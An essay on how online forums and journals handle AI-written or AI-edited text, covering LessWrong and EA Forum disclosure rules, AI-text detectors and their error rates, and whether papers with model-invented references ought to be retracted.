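LessWrong's rule, read literally, seems to cover the posts that Neel Nanda dictates and Gemini turns into prose, because it includes text that a model wrote and a person then edited. Nanda pointed out that several popular posts would have needed a label that many readers would take to mean "slop". The moderators replied that they hadn't had dictation in mind when writing the rule, and that Nanda's posts were fine. One of them agreed that "text written or dictated by a human" would be reasonable wording if the later editing was light. For more heavily edited posts, the same moderator offered to let authors ask for a check before publication and skip the label if the moderators agreed that the author stood behind the text.

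The moderators cared whether Nanda believed everything in the posts. This is a more sensible question than who typed the words, but an outsider can't easily answer it from the text alone.

In September 2025 a lawyer published *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* on LessWrong. It argues that a ban on artificial general intelligence can't define the banned systems as whatever might cause human extinction, because a court could then act only after the harm. It proposes that the law instead prohibit specific, measurable capabilities, much as nuclear treaties limit quantities of plutonium. The post was the second most upvoted of its week.

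A moderator said that a post about precise definitions probably met the letter of the site's 2025 rule, but found it ironic that a model seemed to have chosen much of its phrasing. The moderator quoted the sentence "As a lawyer, I can't overstate how badly this type of definition fails", and argued that someone typing it might notice that it was more extreme than they intended, while someone reading it in a model's draft would be more likely to think it sounded about right.

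The lawyer answered that the ideas and the hyperbole were their own, but that a model had written the summary at the top and trimmed the rest because an earlier reader had complained that the lawyer's posts were too long. If this account is accurate, the model's editing led the moderator to doubt a sentence that was the lawyer's own testimony. The lawyer decided to stop using models to edit posts so that readers would focus on the argument.

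The EA Forum's policy prompted a more basic disagreement. Brad West, a commenter, thought that a rule based on wording missed the worst uses of AI. An author who accepted a model's mistaken research and retold it in their own words wouldn't have to label the post. An author who checked the reasoning and revised the wording with a model over many rounds, until it expressed their thoughts well, would have to. Nick Laing replied that direct contact between people mattered as much as the quality of the argument, and wanted to know whether the words came from the person whose name was on the post. Laing argued that readers can judge an argument for themselves and vote it down if it's bad, but can't tell whose words they are reading.

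West is right that labels for wording don't protect readers from bad research. Laing seems too optimistic that votes will deal with such research, since the solar storms post was featured on LessWrong before an expert judged its plasma physics mostly wrong. But Laing could accept everything West says about accuracy and still want the label, because readers may care who chose the words, just as someone might want to know whether a friend wrote a letter personally.

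Another commenter, Dawn Drescher, asked why ghostwriting by AI should need more attention than ghostwriting by people. Drescher gave the example of busy senior researchers, who sometimes talk through a subject with junior colleagues who then write the article. But there the senior researcher has already done the thinking, and the junior one understands the subject well enough to notice a mistake. A newcomer who asks for 800 words on reward hacking has neither advantage.

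### Whether writers feel like authors

Rules that depend on disclosure can fail even when people know that a text isn't really theirs, because they may not admit it. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler et al., 2024) reports two experiments, with 30 and 96 people, in which participants worked with AI on personalised texts. They generally did not consider themselves the owners or authors of text the AI had generated, but they also did not publicly name the AI as its author. They felt more ownership when they had more influence over the text, and they were more willing to attribute ownership to a ghostwriter they believed was human than to an AI.

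This may help explain why self-disclosure failed on the EA Forum, though low-effort posters may just have wanted to avoid the stigma. The moderators had put the notice at the top partly to discourage AI drafting slightly, which also gave writers a reason not to disclose it. Having more influence over a text can also increase a writer's sense of ownership without improving their understanding. A newcomer who spends an hour rearranging a model's paragraphs may feel that the explainer is theirs without learning what Skalse and colleagues proved.

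### How well detectors and readers recognise model text

If authors can't be relied on to disclose, moderators need a way to recognise model text. Tremlett and Francis found the detector Pangram "remarkably accurate" when moderators used it to settle doubtful cases, but they give no error rates. Early detectors were often unfair to people writing in a second language. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang and colleagues (2023) ran 91 essays from an English test for foreign students through seven detectors, which wrongly flagged 61 per cent of them on average. Detectors have improved since, but even a good one wrongly flags many texts if most were written by people.

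Suppose 100 of a forum's next 1,000 posts are mostly AI-written, and a detector labels 90 of them as AI. If it also labels 1 per cent of the 900 human posts, 9 of its 99 labels will be wrong. If it labels 5 per cent of the human posts, 45 of its 135 labels will be wrong, or one in three. An author whose post is mislabelled on the EA Forum may lose some readers but can dispute the label. On LessWrong, a mistaken score means automatic rejection, which matters more to a newcomer with no earlier posts to point to.

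A detector also doesn't measure exactly what the rules describe. Nanda's posts scored 0.0 on LessWrong's detector, though a model had turned the dictation into prose. The moderators were happy with that score because they thought the posts were fine. But a writer whose model imitates their style well can pass without having thought about the content, and a newcomer who retells a model's mistake in their own words will pass too.

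Some people are very good at recognising model prose. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025), five people who often used language models for writing judged 300 articles, and their majority verdict was wrong about only one. People who rarely used models for writing did little better than guessing. Each article was written by either a person or a model, and text that mixes the two is harder to classify.

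Readers disagreed about whether the lawyer's post sounded like a model's writing. One skimmed it and noticed nothing unusual, remarking that lawyers can sound a lot like models anyway. Another had become suspicious before seeing the moderator's comment, and listed the signs: too much bold type, bulleted lists with bold headings, unnecessary remarks in brackets, groups of three, and a punchy flourish in nearly every paragraph. A third used almost all of these routinely and intended to continue. Someone else ran the post through a detector, which classified about 60 per cent of it as AI-written, with high confidence. The lawyer had described using a model to edit the post, not to write it, and we can't tell from the detector's percentage which description is fairer.

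The moderator who had criticised the lawyer admitted not noticing that a model had helped with another author's post, and took this as a sign that the post was more acceptable. The moderator reasoned that an author who keeps enough control over the prose won't leave obvious traces of the model. This was a fair assumption for the models of 2025, but it weakens as models get better at varying their style.

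Wikipedia warns that some people naturally write like models, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*. An invented reference is stronger evidence of model use than style is, because a careful author would have looked for the paper and failed to find it, but it isn't proof. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that integrity experts welcomed arXiv's ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that there are tools arXiv could use, but that testing and installing them takes a lot of work and they soon go out of date as AI changes and users adapt.

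### Whether to retract papers with invented references

When a published paper contains an invented reference, editors have to decide what that implies about the rest of the paper. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of leading medical journals, argue in *The Lancet* that journals should retract any paper with an invented reference. They reason that authors accept responsibility for the whole paper when they sign it, and that retractions might make other authors check their references more carefully. David Resnik, who studies research integrity at the US National Institutes of Health, told Retraction Watch that the decision should depend on how much the citation supports the study's results.

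Maxim Topaz, whose team found thousands of invented references in biomedical papers, sides with Resnik. Topaz would retract a paper whose conclusions depend on invented references, but thinks a public correction is more proportionate for one or two incidental ones. By February 2026, publishers had taken no action on more than 98 per cent of the papers the team identified.

The disagreement is partly about the purpose of retraction. If retraction exists to warn readers that a paper's findings are unreliable, Resnik's test is the right one, because deleting an incidental reference from a drug trial's introduction doesn't change the trial's data. Bauchner and Rivara also want to deter carelessness, and the role of the reference matters less for that purpose. Dietterich's argument for arXiv's ban supports them in a different way, since an author who didn't check the references may not have checked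 the analysis either.

That inference is reasonable, but it is stronger for some papers than for others. In a survey of 97 researchers that Tay cites, 41.5 per cent copied and pasted reference entries without checking them. Many of them presumably take more care over their data. An editor who finds an invented reference has good reason to examine the rest of the paper before deciding whether to retract it. Automatic retraction would also single out the kind of bad citation that is easiest to prove. One commenter on the Retraction Watch article asked whether journals should also retract every paper that cites real work for claims it doesn't support, or deliberately ignores contrary evidence, and another commenter said they should.

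Editors also disagree about blame. Topaz thinks many of the authors made honest mistakes. Renee Hoch, who oversees publication ethics at the publisher PLOS, points out that research misconduct requires intent, which universities and other institutions have to judge. A reader objected that using a model's output without verifying it can't be an honest mistake. Recklessness seems a fairer description than fraud or bad luck, at least for authors who know that models can invent references.

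Resnik's test is stricter than it sounds when applied to newcomers' writing. An explainer, like a review article, has little evidence apart from its sources, whereas an experiment has its own data. Topaz's team found that the rate of invented references was 57 per cent higher in reviews than in other papers. A correction is enough if the newcomer mentions the warehouse-robot study only in passing, but a paragraph that argues from that study that reward hacking is common in industry has no support once the reference is deleted.

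### Could the writer defend every sentence?

One test of both the words and the thinking is whether the writer could explain and defend every sentence without the model. They may look at their notes and sources, but not ask an assistant what a sentence means or why it is true. Under Hardwig's argument, their defense can include naming someone who has the evidence. A newcomer writing about the block-flipping robot arm, for example, should be able to point to DeepMind's account and explain why the reward failed.

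Nanda would presumably pass, since the argument was complete before it went to Gemini. The lawyer probably would too, though the model's trimming may have made some claims firmer than the lawyer intended. A senior researcher whose junior colleague wrote up their conversation passes if the researcher knows the subject as well as Drescher supposes. The author in West's example, who retells a model's mistaken research, fails despite having chosen every word, so the test catches a case that neither forum's rule on model text covers. It also catches invented experience, because someone who wasn't surprised by a result can't defend "I was surprised by this result".

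A text can be unclear even when its writer understands the ideas and could defend them. This was true of the writer who dictated a long series for Claude to clean up. The writer later explained that the cleaned-up transcripts had seemed good because the writer would have understood them three months earlier, but they were no use to almost anyone else.

The reward-hacking explainer shows a more serious limit of the test. Questions can expose some of its errors. A newcomer asked about the warehouse-robot study can't produce it. If asked where Skalse and colleagues prove that an imperfect reward always makes a system worse, the newcomer has to open the paper and may find that it says "can" instead. But the newcomer would defend the misused term with complete confidence, and nobody can ask about a sentence on Turner's objection because the explainer doesn't contain one. The test only shows whether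 the thinking is the writer's own, and that thinking can still be wrong.

People are also poor judges of whether they pass, as LessWrong's moderators found. A newcomer rereading a fluent paragraph can mistake recognising an explanation for being able to give it. A better test would be for a friend to choose the sentences and ask "How do you know?" The friend doesn't need to know anything about reward hacking to notice when the newcomer struggles to answer. If the newcomer can't defend one sentence in five, five sentences chosen at random will include at least one of those about two times in three.

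A newcomer could also have a model write the whole explainer, then study it until they could defend every line. The thinking would then be partly theirs, and they could honestly answer for the result, but the wording would still be the model's, so publishing it as their own writing would be ghostwriting. LessWrong would require the text to be in a labelled block, and readers like Laing would want to know that a model wrote it before they started reading.
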